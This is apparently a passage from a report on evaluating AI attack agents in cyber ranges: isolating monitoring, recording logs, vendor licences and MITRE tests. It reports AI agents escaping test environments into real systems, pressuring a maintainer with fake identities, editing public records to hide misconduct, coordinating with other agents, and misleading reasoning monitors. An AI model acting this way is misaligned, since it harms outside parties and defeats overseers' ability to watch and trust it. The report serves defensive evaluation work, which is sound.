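The June attackers did something similar far more often. In eight of the ten enterprise runs, they took control of Velociraptor and used it to run commands across the network. Balassone and colleagues write in one place that this happened in every enterprise run, but eight is more likely because at least one attacker never got past the firewalls. None of the five group profiles contained instructions for the model to do this. Administrators also use Velociraptor to run commands across the network, so the attackers' commands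 arrived through a trusted channel and network sensors had nothing unusual to flag.

A commercial EDR console can also let its user control machines remotely, so the problem isn't unique to open source. But the vendor usually hosts that console in its own cloud, while testers who install Wazuh and Velociraptor put the servers inside the range and have to secure them themselves.

A monitoring system in a range can serve the simulated company or keep the testers' own record of the run. The attacker should be able to reach the company's system if it could in real life, and an agent that takes over that system gives the testers a useful result. The testers' record must stay out of the agent's reach. If one server does both jobs, an agent that controls it can change rules, delete alerts or turn off sensors, and the testers may mistake a compromised monitoring system for a stealthy attack.

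Testers can avoid this by sending a copy of every record, as soon as a sensor produces it, to a collector outside the range. The collector should accept records from the test network but not logins, and it should share no passwords with the company's machines. An agent that controls a file server can still stop the forwarding program there, but it can't erase records already sent, and the collector will show when they stopped arriving. Zeek and Suricata can read mirrored traffic through a network port that has no address, so an attacker has nothing to connect to. Velociraptor doesn't belong in the testers' separate system because it is designed to access the machines it monitors.

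Testers should also change every default password in the company's copy before the run, unless weak monitoring is part of the exercise. If they deliberately leave one unchanged, they should report it as a planted weakness. They should protect the log store as carefully as the domain controller, because recorded command lines can contain passwords.

Written instructions to the agent are no substitute for these barriers. During development of the April study, blocked attackers attacked the platform that hosted the range, and one read the defender's instructions, which contained passwords, from a machine the two agents shared. The researchers responded by adding limits to the attacker's prompt and moving the agents to separate machines. Separate machines are much more dependable than prompt limits, which work only if the model obeys them.

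### A lab and a scoring system that anyone can download

*DreadGOAD*, from Dreadnode, a company that builds AI agents for security work, is a heavily modified version of Game of Active Directory, the network that Prinos and Brush also extended for their Defender tests. The full lab has five virtual machines, three domains and more than 50 deliberate weaknesses. Wazuh and Elastic are optional add-ons, so testers have to install one of them to have a detection stack to test. Since both labs are based on the same network, a tester could put Defender in one copy and Wazuh in another, then run the same AI agent against both. That comparison would be more useful than either kind of test alone.

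A drawback of public labs is that their solutions are also public. In the April study, an agent on a Hack The Box network reached 19 of 27 flags, but it had looked up published solutions, and the researchers could verify only 14. Cutting off internet access stops an agent from searching for solutions, but not from recalling any that the model saw in training. DreadGOAD therefore includes a generator that renames people, machines and domains while keeping every attack path intact, so that a memorised walkthrough helps an agent less.

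Dreadnode's *Ares* supplies the lab with opposing AI teams of seven specialised attackers and four defenders who investigate. The defenders search Windows and Sysmon records in Loki, an open-source log store, with the help of prebuilt queries labelled by ATT&CK technique. They recommend a response but don't carry it out, so Ares measures investigation separately from blocking.

Dreadnode presented the system at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. A write-up of the talk, *Jayson Grace & Martin Wendiggensen (Dreadnode), with Shane Caldwell*, explains how the scoring works. A program reads the raw output of the attackers' tools and lists what the attackers verifiably did, ignoring any success an agent merely claims. The defenders' score depends on how well their findings match that list. Ares can also replay the logs of an old attack at their original speed, so Dreadnode can change the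 defenders and retest them on the same evidence.

Over six rounds, Dreadnode's defenders rewrote their own prompts and some of their own code, and their overall score on attacks they had not trained on rose from 54% to 72%. An attack agent's stealth results would look quite different against the first version than against the last, even with the same sensors in the same lab.

In one demonstration, the attackers carried out 175 actions in 34 minutes. The system raised 47 detections and counted 91% of the actions as detected, so a single detection must often have covered several actions. The attackers took control of a domain in under seven minutes, and some detections appeared only after the attack had finished. The defenders saw signs of two password thefts but classified them as ordinary file access and a service start. The 91% therefore includes activity that the defenders misclassified,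 and it comes from a single run that the company chose to show.

Both projects carry open-source licences, so testers could keep using and sharing the published versions whatever a new owner decided about future ones. This may soon matter, because Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) lists a deal between CrowdStrike and Dreadnode as announced but not yet closed.

### The missing automatic layer

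An AI agent that gets past Wazuh might still fail against a commercial product's trained models and automatic responses. A Wazuh server with standard settings raises alerts but doesn't block the attacker, so a test on a range that uses one could make an AI model look more dangerous than it would be in a well-defended company.

Testers can close part of this gap. Wazuh comes with scripts for common responses, such as blocking an address at the firewall, and testers only have to decide which rule triggers which script. Velociraptor can cut a Windows machine off from everything except the Velociraptor server. Containing a stolen domain account would take a fairly short custom script. In one June run with an attacker imitating APT28, the only host to survive was the monitoring server, which had Wazuh's automatic response and a separate tool that bans addresses after repeated failed logins. This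 is weak evidence because it comes from one machine in one run, and either tool might have protected the server.

A scripted response helps measurement because testers can publish exactly what triggers it. AI defenders are less suitable as a fixed part of the range because those in the Alias Robotics studies varied widely in what they did, and several locked themselves out of machines they were meant to protect.

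Scripts can't replace the trained models, though, so a result from an open stack is better evidence about which of two AI agents is stealthier than about how either would fare at a company that runs Falcon.

Another difficulty with open rules is that an AI model may have read Wazuh's during training. Human intruders can study them too, so this is somewhat realistic. Testers could write a few private rules for the same attack steps and compare how often the agent triggers each kind. An agent that avoids the public rules but keeps triggering the private ones has probably learned the public rules rather than how to stay hidden in general.

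## The case for recording everything and judging detection afterwards

The fairest way to compare two sets of detection rules is to test both on the same attack. An AI agent rarely takes the same path twice, so if testers change the rules and run the agent again, they can't tell whether the rules or the agent caused any difference in the results. Some would therefore record activity throughout the range, let the agent attack without blocking it, and run the rules over the stored records later.

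Judging detection afterwards also saves time and money. A run on a range like Zero Energy can last fifteen hours, while a program can usually search the stored logs in minutes. Testers with fifty stored runs can try a new detection rule on all of them, including runs by models that their developers have since withdrawn.

Defensive researchers have worked this way for years with OpTC, a set of records that DARPA, the US military's research agency, produced in 2019. *Stepping out of Flatland* (2023) describes more than 17 billion events from about 500 simulated hosts, with scripts imitating office staff and a red team attacking on three days. Seven years after the attack, *Whetstones* (2026) ran a new detector over some of the records, without rebuilding the network. The detector flagged 82% of attack events in the first scenario and 65–87% in the second, where the red team relied more on legitimate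 tools. In the third, where the red team worked slowly and behaved like ordinary users, it flagged 22–42%.

Rescoring makes it easy to inflate detection results by accident, though. A rule that someone writes after studying an attack will nearly always catch that attack, so testers need to finalize their rules before they see the attack or score them on runs that the people who wrote the rules haven't seen.

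### What to record

| Record | What testers can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Agent transcript, with every tool call, its full output and the exact time | What the agent tried and what it saw in reply |
| Process, login and file events from each machine | Which programs ran, and under which account |
| Packet capture | What crossed the network, even after a machine's own logs stopped |
| Directory and cloud logs | Where accounts logged in and who changed their permissions |
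| Disk snapshots | Files and settings the agent left behind |
| Memory snapshots | Programs and passwords that never reached the disk |

A model can read only so much text at once, so during a long run the software around it periodically replaces earlier parts of the transcript with a summary. Testers should keep the original text as well.

*APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) measured how much each log source contributes to an investigation. It generated logs for 56 intrusions modelled on published reports, then removed some records to see which attack actions an investigator could still establish. In the ten intrusions studied most closely, the full logs were enough to establish 97.3% of the actions, endpoint records alone 85.3%, and network records alone 37.3%. Keeping logs from some sources for less time reduced the share to 65.3%, a larger drop than losing every network record.

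Software generated these logs, so they lack the gaps that a crashed sensor or overloaded forwarder would leave. The shares would probably be lower on a real range.

### Joining one command to its records

In the stolen-password attack on a file server, a tester with the right logs can follow the agent's command through five records.

| Record | What it contains | What links it to the next record |
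|---|---|---|
| Agent transcript | The tool call, with its time and the server's address | Time and address |
| Zeek connection log | A connection from the office computer to the server's file-sharing port | Source address and port |
| Event 4624 on the server | A network logon by the administrator's account | Logon ID |
| Event 4697 on the server | A new service, installed under that logon ID | Path of the service's program |
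| Event 4688 on the server | The start of that program | |

Event 4697 matters because it records the new service together with the logon ID. The new program usually runs under the operating system's own account, so the administrator's name doesn't appear in its start record. Event 7045 also records the new service, but without the logon ID. A tester who had only events 4624, 7045 and 4688 would have to link the use of the password to the program by their timestamps alone.

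*APTInvestBench* includes a longer chain of this kind. Starting from a web request, an AI investigator found a later request for a file called error2.aspx, then an endpoint record showing that the web server's process had created the file. It then used process identifiers to find a program called thinprobe.exe, whose outbound traffic matched an encrypted session in Zeek's log. Of the actions that Wang, Li and colleagues could establish from the full logs, 70.1% needed at least two records. For example, a file-creation record may give only the number of the process responsible, so the investigator needs another record to match that number to a program.

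### Keeping the clocks together

Matching the transcript to the network log depends on accurate timestamps, and AI attackers can work very fast. Elastic Security Labs' *56 AWS API calls in 141 milliseconds* reconstructs an AI-run intrusion into four Amazon cloud accounts from the accounts' activity logs. At the speed in the title, a clock that was off by one second could make an entire burst of commands appear to come before the event that triggered it.

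By default, the Windows login system tolerates clock differences of up to five minutes, so a range can work normally while the timestamps in its logs don't match. A virtual machine restored from a snapshot may also start with an old time until its clock synchronises.

Testers should synchronize every machine, including the sensors and the computer that runs the agent, to the same time server. They should also measure each clock's error before and after the run and store the results with the logs, so that anyone can correct the timestamps later.

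OpTC's users had no such corrections. According to *End-To-End Anomaly Detection for Identifying Malicious Cyber Behavior through NLP-Based Log Embeddings* (2021), the red team's notes give timestamps, process IDs and hostnames, which should make them simple to match to the logs. But *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) reports that the times in the notes often differed from those in the logs by several seconds, and that the attack scenarios had to be verified by hand.

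### Storage for a small range

A range with ten Windows machines, each with 8 GB of memory, might need about 250 GB for a 15-hour run.

| Record | Assumption | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Host and directory logs | 93 MB per machine per day when compressed, ten times that in raw form | 6 GB |
| Packet capture | Average traffic of 5 megabits per second | 34 GB |
| Disk snapshots | 5 GB of changes per machine | 50 GB |
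| Memory snapshots | Every machine, at the start and end | 160 GB |
| Agent transcript | Text only | Under 1 GB |

The 93 MB figure comes from LLNL, a US national laboratory, which collected 13 GB of records from ten workstations over two weeks at a raised logging level. The other assumptions are rough guesses, and packet captures could easily be several times larger if the agent copies big files.

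For IARPA's *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) HSR1* (2025), the US intelligence research agency collected 722.8 GB while 19 human attackers each spent two eight-hour days on a cyber range. That is 38 GB per attacker, close to the table's 40 GB for logs and packets. This is only a partial check on the table's figure, because IARPA's range and sensors may have been quite different.

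More detailed sensors would raise the total. An atomic test is a small scripted action that reproduces one attack technique. In *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026), each test produced more than 62,000 lines of telemetry on average. At 500 bytes a line, a thousand tests would add 31 GB.

Fifty runs at 250 GB each would fit on one large hard drive. Analyzing the records can cost much more than storing them. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates that it used roughly $400,000 in free API credits to investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face.

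### What investigators can recover

OpTC shows how decisions made during recording limit later users. DARPA's contractors converted the host logs to a common format, and the public data don't include the original Windows logs. A tester can't run a rule that checks a Windows field if the conversion dropped it. Some of the unique identifiers were also wrong, and *Corrected version of the DARPA OpTC dataset*, by Majorczyk, Pilastre and Dijoud, provides a partial repair. Testers who convert their logs should keep the raw files as well.

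In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked at how much investigators could learn from a disk. They attacked ten cloud machines, took snapshots of the disks, and gave these to 23 AI models along with alerts and scan results from a security product. The models had to work out what the intruder had done and plan the repairs.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 72.4% across both tasks, and no model found and fixed everything on any machine. The models reliably found problems that an alert pointed to but often missed intrusions that had raised no alert. On average, they scored 75.4% on identifying the intrusion and 58.8% on persistence mechanisms, the changes that let an intruder return after a restart. The researchers built their marking scheme from traces on the machines, so the models often overlooked evidence that was there.

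This pattern is worrying for a stealth test because testers most need to find the actions that raised no alert. A disk snapshot also shows a machine at one moment, so it may contain no trace of a program that ran only in memory, or of a file that the intruder created and securely erased an hour earlier.

Even with better records, an AI model can miss many of an attacker's actions. In *APTInvestBench*, eleven AI models retrieved enough evidence for 44.3% of the recoverable actions on average, and cited enough of it in their reports for only 25.0%. Fixed detection rules at least give the same result each time. An AI model may not, so testers who use one to judge stored runs should report its version and settings.

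### AISI's July 2026 incident

AISI had to reconstruct a series of AI attacks in July 2026. It was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models over 122 runs. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

On 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. They ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. Over the following days, they scanned every transcript automatically and had experts examine the runs by hand.

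According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the review found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35. The agents' most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The transcripts were essential because the project's public page alone could have misled an investigator. The agent had created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier public activity to look harmless.

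Reading the runs together also revealed a connection between them that no single run could have shown. One agent had left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. Those runs were no longer independent, so testers couldn't count them as separate attempts when calculating a success rate.

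The actions had begun on 25 July, three days before the Tor alert. AISI attributes the delay partly to having only general security monitoring, with nothing designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. Testers who judge detection after a run still need a separate live monitor that stops an agent from leaving the range, even if the simulated company inside has no defences.

### Anthropic searches its old runs

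On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Two days later, Anthropic started searching its stored cyber evaluations for anything similar, though none of its own alerts had prompted the search.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents across six runs. Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, in some cases as early as April. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it to them. Anthropic reached two of the organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

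The search had missed one incident, a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found it in a further set of runs with internet access. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for closer review. In its September follow-up, Anthropic reports that the wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

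The fourth incident is a strong practical argument for keeping everything. It was about seven months old when Anthropic found it, and the company could look again only because it still had the transcripts. The incident also shows why some suspicion is warranted when one search of stored records finds nothing, particularly if someone chose in advance which records to search.

### When the agent's account doesn't match the evidence

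A transcript mixes two kinds of evidence. The software around the model records the commands and their output, while the model writes the reasoning. Anthropic's July report relied heavily on that reasoning to conclude that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. In September the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed.

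An experiment on the most serious case, in which Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, helped change Anthropic's view. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of command output from that run without the surrounding context, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the run itself, the model had clearly reached that conclusion after only about 1% of its actions.

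The reasoning could mislead automated reviewers too. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run and found that they would have missed this incident, because Mythos 5's explanations led them to classify the environment as simulated.

An agent that writes "I'll keep a low profile" may be scanning every machine on the network at the same time, so testers should score stealth from sensor data and raw command output.

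### What would the agent have done after a block?

A passive record, like a laboratory test of a product in detect-only mode, can't show how an agent responds to being blocked. Suppose a stored run shows an agent stealing a password in its second hour and taking over the domain in its tenth. If a rule would have caught the theft, a real company might have blocked the account. The agent might then have given up, or found a second account within minutes.

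The time of the first alert is safer to report. Until then, an agent in a passive range faces roughly the same conditions as it would with a blocking product installed, unless it looks for security software and changes its plans when it finds none. Later alerts may come from steps that a blocking product might have prevented.

Researchers can get a partial answer by restarting a stored run. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues did this for AISI's incident in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026). They took a summary of the agent's work from just before it submitted the malicious code, edited the summary, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns while a simulator generated the replies to its commands. Mythos 5 still attacked in every sample after 16 edits indicating that the target was a real person outside the test. When they also added a section telling it not to attack,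 it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. When asked directly about the heavily edited scenarios, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person, which is another reason not to rely on an agent's own account.

Testers could study blocking the same way, by replacing a successful login with a refusal and watching what the agent tries next. But the simulated network may behave unlike the real one, and a capable model may notice. Järviniemi and colleagues excluded GPT-6 Astra from these experiments because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. Anthropic adds that a restarted model may keep misbehaving partly because its earlier misbehaviour is still in the transcript.

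Restoring the range itself would be more faithful. If testers had saved the memory and disks of all ten machines at the same moment, along with the agent's full context, they could restart the attack just before the stolen password and run it several times with the account blocked and several times without. Under the assumptions above, each snapshot needs 80 GB for memory alone, so hourly snapshots would take 1.2 TB for a 15-hour run. Testers could store that much for a few important runs, though probably not for every one.

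Stored records are least useful for judging commercial endpoint products. Testers can run an open detection rule over last month's logs, but they can't load those logs into Defender to find out what Microsoft's own models and automatic containment would have done. To test those features, they have to install the product before the attack starts.

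## Whether licences and vendors permit the test

CrowdStrike's standard licence, which testers must accept before installing Falcon in a range, forbids them to publish how well the product performed. SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks have similar rules. Testers can still use these products, but most will need the vendor's written consent before the test starts.

### CrowdStrike's terms, clause by clause

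CrowdStrike's standard terms, as posted on its website in July 2026, let a customer use Falcon only for the customer's own internal information security. They exclude use for anyone else's benefit and use "for the development of any product or service". The terms probably allow a bank to let an AI agent attack a copy of its own network to check whether its Falcon installation would detect the attack. They probably don't allow an AI developer to run the same test to decide whether a new model is safe to release, because the test is part of developing a product. A company that tests other developers' models would be using Falcon for its clients' benefit, and AISI would be using it for the public's benefit.

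The limit on purpose still applies during a free trial. CrowdStrike also has to approve the trial, can end it at any time with an email, and allows only the customer's employees to take part.

CrowdStrike also forbids customers to "conduct any stress tests, competitive benchmarking or analysis" on its products, or to publish performance data about them. The ban on publishing would clearly cover a report that Falcon raised alerts in 31 of 50 attack runs.

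The ban on testing is harder to interpret. CrowdStrike doesn't define "stress test", which in software usually means overloading a system, not attacking a computer that the system protects. It is also unclear whether "competitive" applies to "analysis" as well as to "benchmarking". If it doesn't, the clause forbids all analysis, even a customer counting its own alerts, which CrowdStrike is very unlikely to intend.

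The clause has one exception, which lets customers compare CrowdStrike's products with others for their own internal use. A company could run the same AI agent against Falcon and Defender to decide which to buy, as long as it kept the results to itself. AI evaluators usually want to run two agents against one product instead. The exception doesn't mention such tests, so they would have to argue that the ban never covered them.

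Publishing only the AI model's score may not avoid the clause either. If a model took over the domain without triggering an alert in 12 of 20 runs, that result also measures Falcon's performance. Leaving the product unnamed, as the accounts of Zero Energy do, may not be enough, because the clause covers any performance data and makes no exception for anonymous results.

Some of the agent's actions could also break the terms. Customers may not circumvent Falcon's functions or use it to develop malware. Attacking the tester's own machines isn't obviously either of these. But the agent in *Autonomous Adversary* began by switching off live monitoring, and an agent that did this to Falcon would be circumventing its functions. An agent that rewrote an attack program until Falcon stopped flagging it would arguably be using Falcon to develop malware. Testers can't promise that neither will happen,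 since they want to see what the agent chooses to do.

CrowdStrike doesn't let third parties use its products, except contractors working for the customer. Many agents run on a model hosted by another company, so anything CrowdStrike's Falcon shows the agent also passes through that company's servers. It is unclear whether this counts as third-party access. CrowdStrike also bars competitors from viewing its products, which could be a problem for an AI developer that sells security software.

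If CrowdStrike finds a breach of these restrictions, it may suspend the customer's access immediately, though it promises reasonable efforts to warn the customer first. A suspension mid-run could stop the alerts while the agent carried on, and the agent would then appear to have evaded detection. The restrictions still apply after the contract ends, so a tester can't avoid them by cancelling the subscription before publishing.

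### Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks

Microsoft's terms are the most permissive of the four. *For Online Services* (February 2025 version) has no general ban on publishing benchmarks, and Microsoft lists Defender for Endpoint among the products that its online service terms cover. SentinelOne's *Solutions Addendum* (last revised May 2026) is the strictest, and Palo Alto Networks' *End User License Agreement* (2025) is between the two in strictness.

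| Vendor | Testing the product | Publishing the results |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | No stress tests or competitive benchmarking, except internal comparisons with other products | Forbidden |
| Microsoft | No specific ban | No general ban, but competitors must allow tests of their own products in return |
| SentinelOne | Only in coordination with the company, and only for a possible purchase | Forbidden |
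| Palo Alto Networks | No specific ban | Forbidden |

Microsoft's rule requires a competitor that publishes a test of an online service to supply, if Microsoft asks, everything needed to repeat the test and to give Microsoft access to the competitor's own product for the same purpose. Microsoft might in theory ask Prinos and Brush's employer for access to NodeZero if it considered the employer a competitor.

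Testers should still check which licence covers each component. Microsoft has separate terms for its Defender app, and the July 2025 version prohibits disclosing benchmark results without written approval. For people who sign in with a work account, their employer's agreement with Microsoft may take precedence over those terms, and it may add other restrictions.

SentinelOne forbids customers to use its platform to test for viruses or other harmful code. Taken literally, this would rule out the ordinary use of an antivirus product, so its meaning is unclear. The company much more clearly forbids testing how well the platform works. In its main customer agreement, it also treats information that a customer gains by using the product as confidential, which could cover an alert log. Trials last up to 30 days and are only for customers considering a purchase.

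Palo Alto Networks lets customers use its cloud services only to secure their own infrastructure, unless they have a separate written contract. It also has laboratory licences, which customers may not use in production. Such a licence would suit a cyber range, which isn't production, but the ban on publishing still applies. The licence dates from February 2025 and is probably still current, because the newest version in Palo Alto Networks' *Legal Document Archive* is from June 2022.

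A small laboratory could lose a lot of money by breaking the usage restrictions. SentinelOne normally limits each side's liability to six months of fees, and Palo Alto Networks limits it to $1 million or the price of the product, whichever is greater. Neither limit applies if the customer breaks those restrictions.

Some licences are less restrictive. Trellix's *End User License Agreement* (2026) allows customers to publish performance tests if the company gives written permission first. Testers need no permission for Wazuh, Suricata and Zeek, because open-source licences let anyone use the software for any purpose and don't restrict what they write about it.

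### A rule that began with databases

Miller and Heymann's *The Cybersecurity Threat Lurking in End-User License Agreements* traces these bans to 1983, when a conference paper compared the speed of seven database systems. Oracle, whose system was one of the seven, responded by changing its licence. People in the industry call such a ban a DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt, one of the researchers behind the comparison.

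In response to a 2021 White House order on cybersecurity, Miller and Heymann, two computer scientists at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, argued that the government should act against such clauses in the licences of tools that search program code for security flaws. They argue that most buyers can't run a proper comparison themselves, so they depend on what the vendor tells them. In most other industries, independent groups can test a product and publish what they find.

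Their best example is a 2009 paper that Miller co-wrote. It compared two leading code-checking tools, Fortify and Coverity, with a skilled human analyst. The tools found only a small percentage of the serious flaws that the analyst found. The licences allowed publication at the time, but both vendors have since forbidden it. Years later, lawyers for one of the companies demanded that the university withdraw the paper. The university's lawyers refused and won. Miller has a stake in this dispute, and code checkers aren't endpoint products, but the case shows that a vendor may demand the withdrawal of results that were legal to publish when they appeared.

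### CrowdStrike takes NSS Labs to court

In February 2017, CrowdStrike tried to stop NSS Labs, a security product tester, from publishing a comparison that included its Falcon software. According to SecurityWeek's *CrowdStrike Sues NSS Labs to Prevent Publication of Test Results* (2017), CrowdStrike had earlier paid NSS for a private test and thought the methods "deeply flawed". CrowdStrike refused to join the public test and told NSS not to use its software. It alleged that NSS then obtained Falcon through a reseller in a sham transaction. CrowdStrike cut off access when it discovered the account.

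CrowdStrike sued on 10 February. A federal court in Delaware refused to block publication on 13 February, and NSS released its results the next day. Falcon scored 74.17%, while Cylance, SentinelOne and Invincea each scored above 99%. NSS acknowledged that Falcon's rating might have been different if it had completed the test, so the low score may partly reflect the suspension. Any AI test that relies on a vendor's goodwill carries the same risk.

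The Register's *SaaS-y security outfit CrowdStrike falls out of love with test lab* reports that the judge rejected CrowdStrike's arguments that NSS had broken its contract with CrowdStrike or interfered with another company's. The judge reasoned that NSS had tested Falcon from the outside, so its review would not reveal trade secrets. The judge also reasoned that CrowdStrike could answer a mistaken review by publishing its own data, whereas NSS would lose a central part of its business if it couldn't publish.

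The judge decided only whether to stop publication before a trial, and the decision depended on the particular contracts involved, so it didn't establish that customers may ignore a DeWitt clause. The two companies settled in 2019, and NSS retracted its Falcon results, acknowledging that it had not configured the product properly.

A similar dispute today might not produce a public ruling. CrowdStrike's current terms require arbitration in London for most disputes with European customers, except those over its intellectual property. An evaluator such as AISI could win its case there without giving other testers a decision to cite.

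The retraction supports the vendors' main argument that a careless test can seriously mislead buyers. A careless reading of Prinos and Brush's logs would likewise have made a working Defender rule look useless. Vendors can also reasonably worry that rivals will design tests to embarrass them and that testers will publish working instructions for evading a product.

But a ban on publishing stops careful tests as well as careless ones, and it lets the vendor choose which results buyers see. Vendors could avoid most of the harm they describe if testers let them check the configuration beforehand and reply to the findings afterwards.

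### How AMTSO handles vendors

The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include vendors and test laboratories, has a procedure for involving vendors in tests. The tester publishes a test plan and notifies the vendors before the test. Vendors can ask to check how the tester has configured their products, and the tester must warn them during the test if a product seems to be malfunctioning. Afterwards, vendors can examine the records and attach comments to the report. The tester must name the product versions, state who paid for the test and keep the logs until all disputes are over.

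AMTSO doesn't require testers to let vendors opt out. The test plan has to state whether vendors can, and a tester who offers the choice must respect the vendor's decision. Vendors decide whether to take part in MITRE's public tests.

In March 2026, AMTSO (2026) confirmed that an EDR test by Venak Security had followed the procedure. Sophos, McAfee and Watchdog had opted out, and Venak had to drop SentinelOne because it couldn't get the product. Venak sent comment forms to CrowdStrike and four other vendors, but none answered. The company behind Avast asked for its product's logs, and the two sides resolved the matter. The procedure evidently works for vendors who want to take part, but it can't make a vendor supply a product, and following it doesn't override a licence.

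Vendor opt-outs do less harm to an AI test than to a buyer's guide, which misleads its readers if it leaves out the weakest products. An AI evaluator may need only one or two products to find out whether an agent can hide. But if only the vendors with the strongest products agree to the test, the agent will look less dangerous than it would be at many companies.

Giving the vendor advance notice is also less of a problem with an AI agent than in an ordinary malware test. A vendor that learns which malware samples are coming can prepare for them, but an AI agent chooses its path during the run, so nobody can tell the vendor that path beforehand. The vendor could still make its product more sensitive for the tester's account, so testers should ask it to confirm that the account has the same settings as an ordinary customer's.

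### What a cooperation agreement should cover

Testers can negotiate a contract to replace the standard terms. Any other valid agreement between CrowdStrike and the customer overrides CrowdStrike's standard terms, and Palo Alto Networks allows wider use under a separate written contract. CrowdStrike accepts changes only with both sides' written consent, so a salesperson's verbal approval isn't enough.

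The contract should name each act it permits that would otherwise be forbidden. For an AI attack test, these include attacking machines that run the product, trying to disable its sensor, and using an agent that runs on a model hosted by another company. The vendor should also agree to contact the testers before suspending the account during a run.

AISI already works with security companies, since SpecterOps helped build Zero Energy. But helping to design a range is a much smaller commitment for a company than letting AISI publish how an AI agent got past its product.

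The testers and the vendor should settle publication rights before the first run. If the vendor can veto a report after seeing the results, favourable reports are more likely to be published than critical ones. It would be better to give the vendor a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to point out errors and write a reply, after which the testers could publish without its approval. A longer delay is reasonable if the agent finds a flaw in the product that criminals could exploit before the vendor fixes it.

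**Anonymised results.** Vendors will probably agree more readily to a test if the published results don't name their products. To help readers interpret an AI agent's score against an unnamed product, testers can report whether the product could block attacks, how automated it was and whether it had a live cloud connection. They would have to withhold the raw logs, because alert names often reveal the product. They could give the product's name in confidence to a second laboratory so that it could repeat the test.

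**Version disclosure.** Customers can't see changes on the vendor's servers, so a test report leaves them out even if it lists software versions, active policies and run dates. When containment events jumped in Prinos and Brush's lab, only Microsoft could have confirmed whether it had changed anything. The contract should require the vendor to record any changes to its detection systems during the test and share at least the dates. Testers who want to hold back updates also need permission, because SentinelOne requires customers to accept any update the platform needs to work properly.

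**Use of the vendor's cloud.** The test should have its own account, so that simulated attacks don't mix with a real company's alerts. A firewall can block all internet traffic except the connection to the vendor. SentinelOne describes a similar setup for customers who try its malware samples, on a separate network that can reach only SentinelOne's management server. The contract should also settle whether the vendor's staff know about the test. In CrowdStrike's Falcon OverWatch service, for example, human analysts look for intruders on customers' machines. If these analysts are watching, the agent faces a much stronger defence than the software alone, so the testers need to know when an analyst intervenes.

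Under their standard terms, vendors can use much of the attack data from a test. CrowdStrike doesn't treat records of commands, scripts and processes as the customer's confidential information unless they identify the customer or contain personal data. It uses the data it collects to protect other customers and improve its products. SentinelOne claims ownership of threat data, detections and telemetry. Palo Alto Networks may use logs and suspicious files for research and product development, though it promises not to train generative AI on data that identifies the customer.

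An AI developer may not want a security company to see what an unreleased model can do. Testers may also worry that a product that learns from early runs will catch the agent more easily in later ones. They could ask the vendor to set the data aside until after the last run. The vendor might reasonably refuse if the data reveals a new attack technique that criminals could soon use on its customers. It could instead tell the testers when it starts using the data, so that they can report the runs before and after that date separately.

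## What published tests of endpoint products teach

Some vendors that forbid customers to publish test results still enter public tests run by outside organisations. The best-known series is MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations, which began in 2018. Staff at MITRE, the US non-profit behind the ATT&CK catalogue, attack a network that contains a vendor's product, then publish what the product recorded at each step. Testers of AI agents have to do much the same, except that the agent chooses its own steps.

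### How a MITRE round works

MITRE first chooses one or more real hacking groups to imitate. Trifiletti explains in *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* that intelligence staff study public reports and malware samples and turn the group's methods into a realistic intrusion. A second team writes the attack tools and helps build the victim network. A third team works out what evidence each step should leave, so MITRE knows what a product could have detected.

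Vendors volunteer for MITRE's tests, and their products are in place before the attack. By then, the vendors know roughly what to expect. In January 2024, MITRE (2024) announced that the year's round would cover ransomware and North Korean attacks on Macs, and it posted the results that December.

In the detection test, the attack runs to the end without interference from the product, and MITRE then categorizes the product's response to each step. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the categories MITRE used up to 2022. The table applies them to an example in which an intruder uses a stolen password to install a service on a file server.

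| Category | What the product would show |
|---|---|
| Not applicable | Nothing, because it has no sensor on that kind of machine |
| None | Nothing, although its sensor was running |
| Telemetry | A record of the new service, with no alert |
| General | An alert that the service looks malicious |
| Tactic | An alert that also identifies the purpose, lateral movement |
| Technique | An alert that also identifies the method, a remote service |

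MITRE marks an alert as delayed if it appeared long after the attack step. It uses a different mark if the alert appeared only because the vendor had changed the product's configuration. In separate protection tests, where the product may block the attack, MITRE records the step at which it did so.

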